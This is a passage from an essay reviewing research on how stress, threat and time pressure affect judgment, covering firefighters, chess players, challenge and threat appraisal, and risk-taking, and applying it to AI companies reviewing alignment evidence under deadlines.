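Threat can make people better at learning that they are in danger, so it doesn't simply make them worse at handling evidence. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Neil Garrett and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them the real frequencies and then asked again. People usually adjust their estimates more when the news is good. For example, someone who puts their risk of card fraud at 30 per cent will change their estimate more if told the true figure is 20 per cent than if told it is 40. Under threat this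 bias disappeared, because people took in the bad news better.

Garrett and colleagues found the same pattern in on-duty firefighters, whose anxiety differed naturally. This finding is useful because so much of the other evidence comes from students, although an experiment that creates the threat gives better evidence of cause than a study that only observes it. The result is encouraging for a company judging alignment evidence, because reviewers who are somewhat afraid of the model might give an alarming test result the weight it deserves, when relaxed reviewers would explain it away.

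Other studies suggest the opposite. In a review described in a press release from the Association for Psychological Science (2012), Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall concluded that stressed people pay more attention to positive information and discount negative information. According to Mather, stress seems to help people learn from positive feedback and impair their learning from negative feedback. In an experiment described by New York University, images that had been safe began to come with electric shocks, and stressed participants were slower to start treating those images as dangerous.

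The kind of learning may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues told people a number, while participants in the New York experiment had to learn from experience that something safe had become dangerous. If that is the reason, a stressed reviewer might respond well to a report that states a risk plainly, while a stressed researcher who works with a model every day might be slow to notice that its behaviour has changed. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of learning side by side, so this is a guess.

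### Patience, and decisions that stress improves

People often assume that stress makes them short-sighted. Researchers study this through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A standard formula is:

present value = *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is the person's impatience. If someone can have €20 now or €40 in a month, a *k* of 0.5 per month makes the €40 worth about €27 today, so they wait. With a *k* of 1.5, it is worth €16, so they take the €20.

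Forbes and colleagues pooled 14 effects from 11 experiments and found no reliable influence of acute stress on these choices. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20, so a modest effect is still possible. An earlier meta-analysis had found that stressed people were considerably more impatient, but most of its studies did not create stress in a laboratory. Many used questionnaires about stress in people's lives, and impatience may well make people's lives more stressful. A company that trades long-term safety for an early release may be responding to its competitors and investors, and these experiments give little reason to attribute its decision to acute stress among its executives.

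Stress can even accompany better decisions. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, by Akinola, describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful situation and then had to decide quickly, in a simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers whose cortisol rose more made fewer errors. All the officers had been through the stressful situation, so this correlation doesn't show that they did better than they would have done calm. But they were trained people making a decision about a threat, and a narrow focus on danger should be most useful for that kind of decision.

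In many experiments, the threat has nothing to do with the task. Students solve word puzzles while worrying about shocks, or pack imaginary bags after a humiliating interview. In the doctoral thesis *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) gives this as one likely reason findings on threat and complex decisions are so mixed. Other likely reasons are too much reliance on overall scores and too little attention to what motivates people. Laycock built a virtual world in which the threat was part of the decision. Reviewers at an AI company could face both kinds of threat at once. Fear of what the model might do would draw their attention to the alignment evidence, while fear of losing their jobs or their company's lead would draw it away.

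## The case that experienced people decide well at speed

Researchers in naturalistic decision making study skilled people at their real work. They think laboratory findings make experts look worse than they are, because a student who chooses between gambles or solves puzzles under threat of electric shock cannot draw on years of practice. In their view, a veteran fire commander who recognises the kind of fire rarely needs to compare options.

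Jens Rasmussen, in Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993), gives an example from electronics repair in the US Navy. Researchers in the 1960s called the technicians unsystematic because they took measurements whose results they could have deduced. But the researchers were judging them by how much they learned from each measurement, when the main aim of most repair work is to get the equipment running quickly. Rasmussen found that expert troubleshooters were more sparing with measurements that could be disruptive, such as a test that might shut down a live control system. He concedes that they often made errors, and treats this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. That is a good defence when a technician can try again, but a weaker one when a first mistake could cause serious harm.

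### What fire commanders remembered

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, expected commanders under time pressure to compare only two options at a time, which they thought was a radical hypothesis. To test it, they interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 challenging incidents. Officers first described each incident in full. The interviewers then went back through it, built a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and considered at each point.

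The researchers counted a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently, even if no alternative had crossed the officer's mind. Sometimes the interviewers had to suggest one, such as a mistake a novice might make. They found 156 decision points:

| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation and acted on it | 127 | 81% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |
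| Worked out a new option | 11 | 7% |

The hypothesis had not been radical enough, because officers usually considered one option at a time. They reported making 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute. That figure excludes the time they spent understanding the situation, which Klein and colleagues think was often the most important part.

### How a recognition-primed decision works

From these interviews the researchers built a model of the recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a familiar kind of situation and mentally tests the first workable action. It has five steps:

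1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy roof, and considers them together with the goals and likely causes.
2. These match a familiar kind of situation, which the commander knows from many similar fires.
3. The match brings expectations about what should happen next, and a queue of typical actions with the most typical first.
4. If there is any doubt about the first action, the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for problems.
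5. The commander then goes ahead, adjusts the action, or rejects it and tries the next in the queue.

One officer went through this sequence at a highway overpass. A woman had jumped and was hanging, semi-conscious, from the supports of a road sign, while two of his crew held her arms and legs. The usual tool for securing her was a harness that fastens from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. He judged that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, but it had the same problems, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind. He called for one within a minute of arriving.

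The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes were no longer a main rescue tool and he never thought of one. He had stopped searching at the first action that seemed workable, which looks like premature closure. But his crew were struggling to hold her, and a longer search would have had its own risks.

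Commanders can also recognize that they have misread a situation when it doesn't develop as they expect. In another incident, an officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, and it had little effect. The house was also growing very hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water did not fit together as they normally do.

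### Doubts about the interviews

Officers might have weighed two options for a few seconds and later remembered only the one they chose. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years before the interview. The researchers also had to infer many of the answers. Because each incident took three to seven hours to code, they never measured whether independent coders would agree.

Klein and colleagues reply that they looked first for signs that officers had compared options, and considered other explanations only when they found none. They asked officers to recall what they had seen, heard and thought instead of asking why they acted. When interviewers raised alternatives, the officers insisted that they had not considered them. The incidents were also unusually hard, so comparison should have been more common than in routine work. These points make it unlikely that the interviewers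 led officers to say they had not compared options, though the officers' memories may still have been incomplete. Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

Selection bias is a harder objection to answer. Every officer had at least 12 years' experience, and commanders whose quick decisions went badly may have lost their posts, or their lives, before anyone could interview them. A defender could reply that the theory is about skilled people, not everyone with long service, and that the officers did describe some failures. But that defence requires an independent way to identify who is skilled. The researchers did not score whether the decisions were correct, so the interviews are much weaker evidence of how well commanders decide than of how they decide.

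### Chess under time limits

Chess decisions can be scored, because strong players or computers can judge every move. In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had two grandmasters rate moves from normal and speed games. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a reply to a 2003 paper by Chabris and Hearst, reports that the loss of quality at speed seemed small. But Chabris and Hearst had pointed out that the ratings failed to separate masters from much weaker players even in normal games. Ratings that crude could easily miss a real decline among the masters.

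Chabris and Hearst used a computer to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best choice. They compared games between the same grandmasters under different conditions:

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold (players could not see the board) | Under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

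The grandmasters blundered once every 146 moves when they had less than a sixth of the time, up from once every 199. Chabris and Hearst called the decline substantial, but Gobet considers a 36.5 per cent increase in blunders small for such a large cut in thinking time. He argues that grandmasters would have got much worse if they relied mainly on searching through possible moves, so they must rely heavily on recognising patterns. Both readings fit the numbers, since an increase of this size is good evidence that grandmasters rely heavily on recognition but still matters a great deal if one blunder can be ruinous. Gobet also notes that the computer caught only gross mistakes, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones.

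Evidence from players' ratings also conflicts. In research by Bruce Burns, described in innovations-report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*, ratings from normal chess accurately predicted results in blitz, where players have about 7.5 seconds per move. The best players therefore stay ahead in blitz, but everyone might be playing worse. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) also disputes the assumption that blitz players have no time to calculate. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, concluded that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

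### Why the quickest moves are often the best

The largest body of evidence from professional chess games seems to favour speed. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between players rated at least 2,500, the standard for a grandmaster. They excluded each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often memorise. Players found the computer's best move 56.5 per cent of the time, and their chance of finding it was 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute they spent on a move.

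But players choose how long to think, and they move quickly when the answer is obvious. Suppose that after one minute a player finds the best move in 90 per cent of easy positions and 40 per cent of hard ones, and that after five minutes the figure for hard positions rises to 55 per cent. If the player spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, the quick moves will be the best ones more often (90 per cent against 55), even though the extra time helped in the hard positions.

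Sunde and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by measuring how much searching the computer needed and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. With these measures and the time left on the clock held constant, an extra minute of thought still went with a chance of playing the best move that was 1.6 percentage points lower. But a position that is easy for a computer may be hard for a person, and vice versa, so the controls probably don't remove all the differences in difficulty.

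The same data contain evidence that time pressure does harm. Among moves that took equally long, players did about 0.6 points better for every extra ten minutes they had left. Their chance of finding the best move was 4.3 points lower in the ten moves before the fortieth, after which players receive extra time. Sunde and colleagues suggest that stress or mental load might be responsible. These comparisons also leave out the most direct harm of a short clock, which is that players think for less time.

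The disagreement with Chabris and Hearst is therefore smaller than it looks. In their comparison, the game's format limited players' time, and players blundered more when they had less of it. Sunde and colleagues mostly observed players dividing their own time, and players who do this well will often be fast when they are right. In research described in Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, the share of available moves in a position that were blunders affected error rates far more than time did, and time had no effect until players had less than ten seconds for a move.

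Knowing when to slow down seems to be part of expertise. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million games. For each position, they measured the benefit of thinking as the gain in winning chances from playing the move a chess program selects after a deep search instead of the one it selects after a shallow search. Players spent longer on positions where this benefit was greater, and stronger players adjusted their time to it more. This supports a modest version of the naturalistic view, in which experts act on recognition when they can and think when they need to. A deadline that leaves no time to think would take away some of their skill.

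### When a simple rule beats a complicated one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues make a bolder claim: a heuristic can be more accurate than a thorough method, even without a deadline. In Payne and colleagues' simulations this could not happen, because the thorough method used the correct weight for every cue. In real life people have to learn the weights from past cases, and if there are few cases they will mistake coincidences for patterns. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

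expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the average error that remains because the rule is too simple. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the rule had been learned from different cases. Noise is the variation that no rule could predict. For an ordinary linear rule, the variance is about *k*σ² ÷ *n*, where *k* is the number of weights to learn, *n* is the number of past cases and σ² is the size of the noise.

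Suppose σ² is 1. A rule with five cues has no bias, while a rule with one cue has a squared bias of 0.1 because it ignores the other four. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, their errors are:

| Past cases | One cue | Five cues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With 20 cases, the simple rule is more accurate. The complicated rule would improve with more cases but not with more thinking time. If the ignored cues were important enough to make the simple rule's squared bias 0.5, however, the complicated rule would be more accurate even with 20 cases. Some intermediate methods keep every cue but shrink the uncertain weights.

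An AI company will have few past cases of models that passed its tests and later proved misaligned. That is a reason to distrust an elaborate scoring system whose weights come from those cases, but it also makes it hard to know which single cue to trust.

The heuristic closest to the fireground model is to take the first option that comes to mind. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Medvegy and colleagues with 34 chess players, in which the first move players thought of was usually better than the second, and the second better than the third. Time pressure harmed the choices of weaker players but not those of grandmasters. When Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 players who were weaker on average but still far from beginners, the first move was not reliably better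 than later ones. Both experiments used the same four positions, and the grandmaster group had only about ten people, so it is uncertain how strong a player must be before their first ideas can be trusted.

### When nothing looks familiar

Even long experience may not prepare someone for a new kind of problem. In one of the fires that Klein and colleagues studied, a tank ruptured at an oil and gas pumping station, and the burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of their commanders had seen anything like it. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, while commanders in all the other incidents did so at 10 of 134. Much of the comparison took place in group discussions, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

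Comparing options did not make up for the missing experience. The chiefs spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped fighting the fire on the third day to plan. One said, "our heads were like stone." The fire took seven days to contain, and Klein and colleagues give much of the credit to consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

Preparation can make more situations familiar. In *What Fast Decisions Depend On*, Wolfberg (2026) draws on work with military officers and intelligence analysts to argue that decisions under pressure depend on what people have practised beforehand. An AI company could likewise rehearse its response to an alarming test result, but it would have more trouble finding consultants who had already judged whether an AI system could be trusted to do alignment research.

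## The case that the effect depends on how people appraise the demand

The effect of pressure may depend on whether people believe they can cope with it, which would help explain why studies of stress so often produce conflicting results. Experiments and examination trials give this view some support, but the average effects are small and hardly any of the studies measured expert judgment.

### Weighing demands against resources

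James Blascovich and Joe Tomaka set out the main model in 1996. It covers situations in which people have to perform, care about the result and usually expect someone to judge them, such as an exam or a job interview. People weigh the demands (effort, uncertainty, danger) against their resources (skill, knowledge, familiarity, help from others). They are in a state of challenge if their resources seem to match or exceed the demands, and in a state of threat if their resources seem to fall short. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) treats the two states as ends of a scale, so a person can be more or less challenged. According to *Understanding Police Performance Under Stress*, people make this appraisal largely automatically and revise it as the situation changes.

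The same deadline can therefore make people feel either challenged or threatened. Suppose two reviewers each have ten working days to assess a new AI model. One has reviewed its three predecessors and expects to need eight days, so she is likely to feel challenged. The other is new to the work and expects to need fifteen, so he is likely to feel threatened. Their reactions may also change while the deadline stays the same. She may start to feel threatened if she gets a test result on day six that she can't explain, and he may start to feel challenged if he gets an experienced colleague to help.

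### What the heart and blood vessels do

The heart beats faster and harder in both states, so a pulse reading can't tell them apart. Researchers instead measure cardiac output, which is how much blood the heart pumps per minute, and the resistance of the blood vessels:

resistance = average blood pressure ÷ cardiac output

In a challenge state, the vessels widen and cardiac output rises. In a threat state, the vessels stay as they are or tighten, cardiac output changes little, and the body also releases more cortisol. Some made-up but realistic readings show the difference:

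| State | Blood pressure (mmHg) | Cardiac output (litres per minute) | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 90 | 5.0 | 18 |
| Challenge | 96 | 6.4 | 15 |
| Threat | 105 | 5.0 | 21 |

Researchers often put both measures on a common scale and combine them into one index. This is useful because people may not know, or may not admit, that they feel unable to meet the demand.

*Challenge and Threat*, a critical review from 2019, proposes that people can be challenged, threatened, both or neither, rather than placing them on a single scale from challenge to threat. Hase and colleagues describe a study of elite footballers in which players whose hearts and blood vessels responded little performed worse than both the challenged and the threatened players. One explanation is that these players had stopped trying. If so, a reviewer who stays calm is not necessarily performing well.

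### Smiles, frowns and the pregnancy of an elephant

Most research on the model measures performance in sport or exams. *Decisions Under Distress* (Kassam, Koslov and Mendes, 2009) is more relevant here because it measured how people made estimates. The researchers randomly assigned 103 people, with an average age of 22, to three groups. Two groups took a version of the Trier test, in which they described their strengths and weaknesses to two interviewers and then answered questions. About 30 seconds into the speech, one group's interviewers began to nod, smile and lean forward, while the other group's shook their heads, frowned and crossed their arms. The third group did the same tasks alone, with nobody judging them.

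The interviewers' behaviour changed people's appraisals as intended. People who saw frowns rated the demands at 4.6 and their resources at 3.8, while people who saw smiles rated the demands at 3.9 and their resources at 4.3. Both groups showed signs of bodily arousal, so the experiment compared two kinds of stress rather than stress with calm.

Everyone then had two minutes to answer nine trivia questions designed to make them start from a number they already knew. One question was how long an African elephant is pregnant. Most people don't know the answer, but they know that human pregnancy lasts nine months and that elephants are bigger, so they start at nine and adjust upwards. The correct answer is 22 months, but they usually stop too soon, which is also a form of premature closure. Adjusting takes effort, and earlier research had found that people adjust less when they are drunk, hurried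 or distracted.

Kassam and colleagues measured how far each answer was from its starting point, put the distances for the nine questions on a common scale and averaged them. The group that saw smiles scored 0.11 and the group that saw frowns scored −0.13. The spread within each group was about 0.4, so the effect size is roughly 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw smiles adjusted more than about 73 per cent of the people who saw frowns did.

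The effect is moderate, but the evidence for it is fragile. The test across all three groups was only marginally significant, although the planned comparison between smiles and frowns was clearer. The paper doesn't compare either group with the people who were alone, so approval may have helped, disapproval may have done harm, or both. People with a stronger cardiovascular threat pattern adjusted less, as the model predicts, but only 47 people had usable readings for that analysis. Approval may also have improved people's mood, which could have affected their answers in other ways.

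The paper also doesn't report whether the answers were more accurate. Larger adjustments usually improve accuracy when people stop too soon, but reduce it when the starting point is already close. A reviewer who starts from the previous model's level of risk should adjust a long way if the new model is very different and hardly at all if it is nearly the same. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* finds no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor, which casts doubt on what the task measures.

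### How strongly challenge goes with better performance

Reviews of the wider research mostly link a challenge state to better performance. *The relationship between challenge and threat states and performance* (Hase, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 38 studies with 3,257 participants, most of them students. People in a challenge state did better in 28 studies, although in three of these the advantage depended on other conditions. Nine studies found no significant effect, and one favoured threat. A meta-analysis by Behnke and Kaczmarek (2018) also found that cardiac output and vessel resistance predicted performance, and that an index combining the two predicted it less strongly. All its participants were young adults.

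The 2025 review by Hase, Nietschke and colleagues gives the best estimate of how strong the link is. It pooled 62 later studies with 7,418 people. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with performance | Confidence interval | Likely range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own appraisals | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.21 | −0.13 to 0.43 |
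| Combined cardiovascular index | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | −0.24 to 0.42 |
| Vessel resistance (higher means more threat) | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 | −0.35 to 0.17 |
| Cardiac output | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.13 | −0.25 to 0.36 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.16, is small. Squaring it shows that people's appraisals account for about 3 per cent of the variation in performance. If appraisals and performance both follow a bell curve, someone with a more favourable appraisal than most has about a 55 per cent chance of performing better than most. The last column shows that in some settings the relationship could disappear or reverse.

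A correlation also doesn't show that the appraisal caused the performance. Good mathematicians expect to cope with a maths exam because of their ability, and they would probably do well whatever they expected. Only five of the 62 studies directly put people into one state or the other.

Behnke, Kosakowski and Kaczmarek (2020) told 82 men playing a competitive video game that their first-round score was better or worse than other players' scores. This feedback did not improve performance, but men with more gaming experience, who already thought they were better than other players, scored higher. Hase and colleagues, however, describe research on cricketers that still found an advantage for challenge after accounting for past performance. A later study by the same team failed to reproduce an influential finding that athletes' cardiovascular responses before the season predicted their batting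 during it.

### Telling people that stress can help

If appraisals affect performance, changing them should change performance too. Researchers have tested this through reappraisal, teaching people to see a racing heart as a resource instead of a sign that they are failing. Before a GRE, the US graduate admissions test, Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues gave some students a short message saying that anxiety needn't hurt their score. If they felt anxious, they were to remember that "your arousal could be helping you do well". These students scored higher in maths than students who didn't get the message, but not in the verbal section. Only 28 students took part. Much stronger evidence comes from the team's later studies of 81 and 339 students, which also found benefits in maths exams.

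In *A synergistic mindsets intervention protects adolescents from stress*, Yeager, Bryan and colleagues (2022) used an online session of about 30 minutes to teach young people both that they can develop their intelligence by taking on challenges and that their stress response can fuel good performance. They reported repeatable improvements in how the young people responded to stress, but these improvements do not necessarily mean better decisions.

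Across such trials, the gain in performance is small. Bosshard and Gomez (2024), in *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance*, pooled 35 randomised studies with 5,638 people and found an effect size of 0.23, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. When Bosshard and Gomez adjusted for 11 studies that seemed to be missing, the effect fell to 0.14, enough to reach about the 56th percentile.

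The effect of reappraisal also varied with the comparison group. It was 0.20 in trials where that group received no message about stress, and 0.31 where it received a different message, such as advice to ignore stress. The difference could be due to chance, but unhelpful advice to the comparison group may have made reappraisal look better than it is.

Bosshard and Gomez cite an earlier meta-analysis in which these methods slightly improved how people felt about stress but had no significant effect on their physical responses. This is a problem for the theory, because if the benefit comes from moving people from the threat pattern to the challenge pattern, measurements such as cardiac output should change. The change may be too small to detect, or reappraisal may work in another way, for example by stopping people from worrying about being nervous.

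A large preregistered trial with 300 male video game players was also discouraging. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* tested a version of Yeager's method over two weeks. Hase and colleagues reported no link between challenge or threat and performance.

### Deadlines at work

Laboratory stress lasts minutes, but a company reviewing alignment evidence would work under pressure for weeks or months. Organisational psychologists divide work pressures into challenge stressors, such as deadlines, heavy workloads and responsibility, and hindrance stressors, such as red tape, office politics and unclear roles. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Jeffery LePine, Nathan Podsakoff and Marcie LePine found that challenge stressors were associated with better performance and hindrance stressors with worse, though both were associated with more strain. These categories can mislead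 because they describe how people typically see a pressure, and some managers in Maule and Summers's survey saw time pressure as a hindrance.

Teresa Amabile of Harvard and her colleagues studied time pressure as it happened, using the work diaries of 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven US companies. One man wrote that he considered his project a death march after his team leader extended everyone's required office hours to 8 am–7 pm and told them not to make plans for the next three weekends.

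Amabile calls the usual kind of time pressure a treadmill, in which people run all day to meet unrelated demands and get nowhere on their most important work. In remarks quoted in Goforth's *Time Pressure at Work*, she says that this kills creativity and that low to moderate pressure is generally best. But some people were very creative under high pressure. They felt they were on a mission, had an urgent deadline they believed in, and could ignore everything else. In an interview for Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*, her examples of such urgency included a customer in desperate need and a competitor about to release a similar product.

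This evidence is observational, so the sense of mission may not have caused the creativity. Managers may protect their most promising projects from interruption, and people may feel a sense of mission because the work is going well. Creativity is also different from accuracy, though a safety reviewer needs some creativity to think of different reasons a model might have passed a test.

People at an AI company may well feel they are on a mission. If that mission is to release a model before a competitor does, they may put their best ideas into getting it through the review. A tight deadline may do less harm if the mission is to find out whether the model is safe, provided the reviewers have no other duties.

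### More confidence, or better judgment?

Few of these studies come close to testing expert judgment. The 62 studies in the 2025 review include nine on maths, eight on competitive video games and many on throwing, darts, golf or football. Only one used a medical test. The participants' average age was about 22. Researchers have begun to try reappraisal on professional tasks. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating stress arousal reappraisal and worked example effects* concerns breaking bad news to patients, which is a different skill from making the right diagnosis.

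People also do better in exams and sports when they try hard and don't hesitate, so confidence may help them there. In a safety review, hesitation may be the right response to weak evidence. A threat response could even help with some kinds of judgment. In 2011 Shawn Ell and colleagues reported that people with stronger threat responses were better at learning to sort things into categories. On-duty firefighters were better at taking in bad news when they were more anxious.

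The greatest danger is that a challenge state will raise confidence more than accuracy. Challenge is partly a belief about one's own ability, and a message can strengthen that belief without improving the ability. The company in the earlier example needs to be more than 99 per cent sure of a model before approving it. Under threat, its reviewers might say they are 97 per cent sure and be right 95 per cent of the time, so the company refuses. In a challenge state, they might say they are 99.5 per cent sure and be right 96 per cent of the time, so the company approves. The company's decision is then worse even though its reviewers are more accurate. None of the reviews of challenge and threat measured calibration, so nobody knows how often this happens.

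A company can avoid some of this risk by giving reviewers more resources instead of persuading them that they have enough. Extra staff, better tests and practice on earlier models should make them feel more able to cope, and would give them good reason to feel that way.

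## Whether acute stress changes willingness to take risks

Acute stress could change people's decisions by making them more or less willing to take risks, even if it doesn't affect how well they reason. Researchers have tested this mainly by offering people small bets with known odds. Some found that stress made people take more risks, some found that it made them take fewer, and some found no change. The average effect seems to be small, and its direction is uncertain.

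### Caution over gains, boldness over losses

Suppose someone can choose between an 80 per cent chance of winning $0.75 and a 20 per cent chance of winning $3. Both options have an expected value of $0.60 (0.8 × $0.75 and 0.2 × $3). Risk aversion is a preference for the safer of two such options, and most people show it when they stand to gain.

If the same amounts are losses, each option costs $0.60 on average. People tend to prefer the 20 per cent chance of losing $3, because it leaves them an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing. This switch from caution over gains to risk seeking over losses is called the reflection effect.

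One explanation is that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A simple model of this is:

subjective value = probability × amount^*r*

Someone with an *r* of 1 considers only expected value, and someone with a lower *r* is cautious about gains. If *r* is 0.5, the safer bet, an 80% chance of winning 0.75, is worth 0.8 × √0.75, or 0.69. The riskier bet, a 20% chance of winning 3, is worth 0.2 × √3, or 0.35. When the bets are for losses, both values become negative, so the same person prefers the riskier bet.

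Wording alone can produce a similar switch. *Stress, Risk, and Reward in Financial Decision-Making* (Aguirre, 2013) describes a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. A company's willingness to take risks could therefore depend on whether it sees a rival's lead as a loss.

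Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado of Rutgers University reported in 2009 that stress strengthens the reflection effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *From Stress to Financial Mess*, volunteers who had put a hand in ice water were more cautious about gains and bolder about losses than those who had used room-temperature water. The researchers attributed this to people falling back on automatic responses under stress.

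### Five later experiments

Later experiments did not confirm this pattern. Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), in *Stress effects on framed decisions*, had students bet on dice after the Trier test or a milder version of it. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, used lotteries that paid real money and did not tell people the results as they went along. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, asked people to choose two hours after the stress.

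The other two experiments were larger. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) tested each participant on two days, with an equal chance of ice water or lukewarm water each day. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (Bendahan, Goette and colleagues, 2016) compared people at three points in the first hour after stress began.

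| Experiment | People | Stressor | When people chose | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pabst and colleagues | 80 | Trier test | About 25 minutes after it began | No change | Less risk |
| Buckert and colleagues | 75 | Group Trier test | Straight after it ended | More risk, but only among the 26 whose cortisol clearly rose | No change |
| Yamakawa and colleagues | 26 (all men) | Trier test | Two hours after it ended | Less risk, but only when expected values were equal | No change |
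| Sokol-Hessner and colleagues | 120 | Ice water | From about 15 minutes after it began | No change | No change in loss aversion |
| Bendahan and colleagues | 352 | Group Trier test | At three points in the first hour | More risk at first, but not later | Not tested |

### Could timing or sex explain the conflict?

The stress response changes from minute to minute, so its effect on risk-taking might too. Bendahan and colleagues asked people how high the chance of winning 20 Swiss francs would have to be before they gave up a certain 10 francs. Someone indifferent to risk would say 50 per cent. Unstressed people said about 65 per cent, while people who had just been through a stress test accepted lower odds. Among people who chose later, the stressed and unstressed did not reliably differ. But the last group to choose had also just been through a second bout of stress, so time may not be the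 reason.

Other results contradict this sequence. Yamakawa and colleagues describe an earlier dice experiment by Pabst, Brand and Wolf in which people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after stress and took more risks after 28 minutes. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* also found fewer risky choices straight after stress, in a task that offered only gains. The paper suggests that people chose the certain option partly because it took less effort than working out the gamble.

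Results also differ between experiments with similar timing. The stress test in Buckert and colleagues' experiment lasted about half an hour, so participants began choosing roughly as long after the start of stress as Pabst and colleagues' students did. Only Buckert and colleagues found riskier choices about gains, and only in some participants.

Sex is another possible explanation. *Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking* (Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick, 2009) reports an experiment in which people earned money by pumping up a balloon on a screen, but lost it if the balloon burst. Stress made men take more risks and women fewer. If the two changes were equally large, an experiment with as many women as men would show no average effect.

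But Bendahan and colleagues found no such difference between the sexes in their sample, which included 142 women. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues list three earlier studies that found a difference and four that did not. The men in Yamakawa and colleagues' experiment became more cautious rather than bolder, although they made their choices two hours after the stress.

### Bad learning and bad bets

Stress can also appear to change people's appetite for risk when it changes what they learn. Players of the balloon game don't know when the balloon will burst, so they have to find out from experience. In another common task, people learn by trial and error which decks of cards lose money. Someone who learns slowly will keep choosing the losing decks and appear to like risk.

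Buckert and colleagues withheld feedback so that participants could not learn from the outcomes of their choices. People whose cortisol rose under stress chose the gamble over a certain gain 54 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for unstressed people, which suggests that learning does not fully explain the effect of stress on risk-taking. But the stressed group as a whole did not differ from the unstressed group. The difference appeared only when the researchers divided stressed people by their cortisol response, and they acknowledge that people who like risk may simply have a stronger cortisol response to the stress test.

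In Pabst and colleagues' dice game, which was played for imaginary money, the riskier bets also had lower expected values. A bet on one number won €600 one time in six, for an expected value of €100, while a bet on four numbers won €300 four times in six, for an expected value of €200. A player who moves to the safer bet may have become more cautious or may have worked out which bet pays better on average.

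In their meta-analysis, Starcke and Brand found a clear effect of stress only where taking risks was a losing strategy. This suggests that stress makes people worse at recognising a bad bet rather than more willing to take risks. But Pabst and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, because the stressed students in their study chose better bets when they stood to lose.

Yamakawa and colleagues varied which option had the higher expected value. Stressed and unstressed men made similar choices when one option was better, and differed only when the expected values were equal and the choice involved gains. If this result is right, stress changes close decisions but doesn't make people accept clearly bad gambles.

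### Small samples and a careful null result

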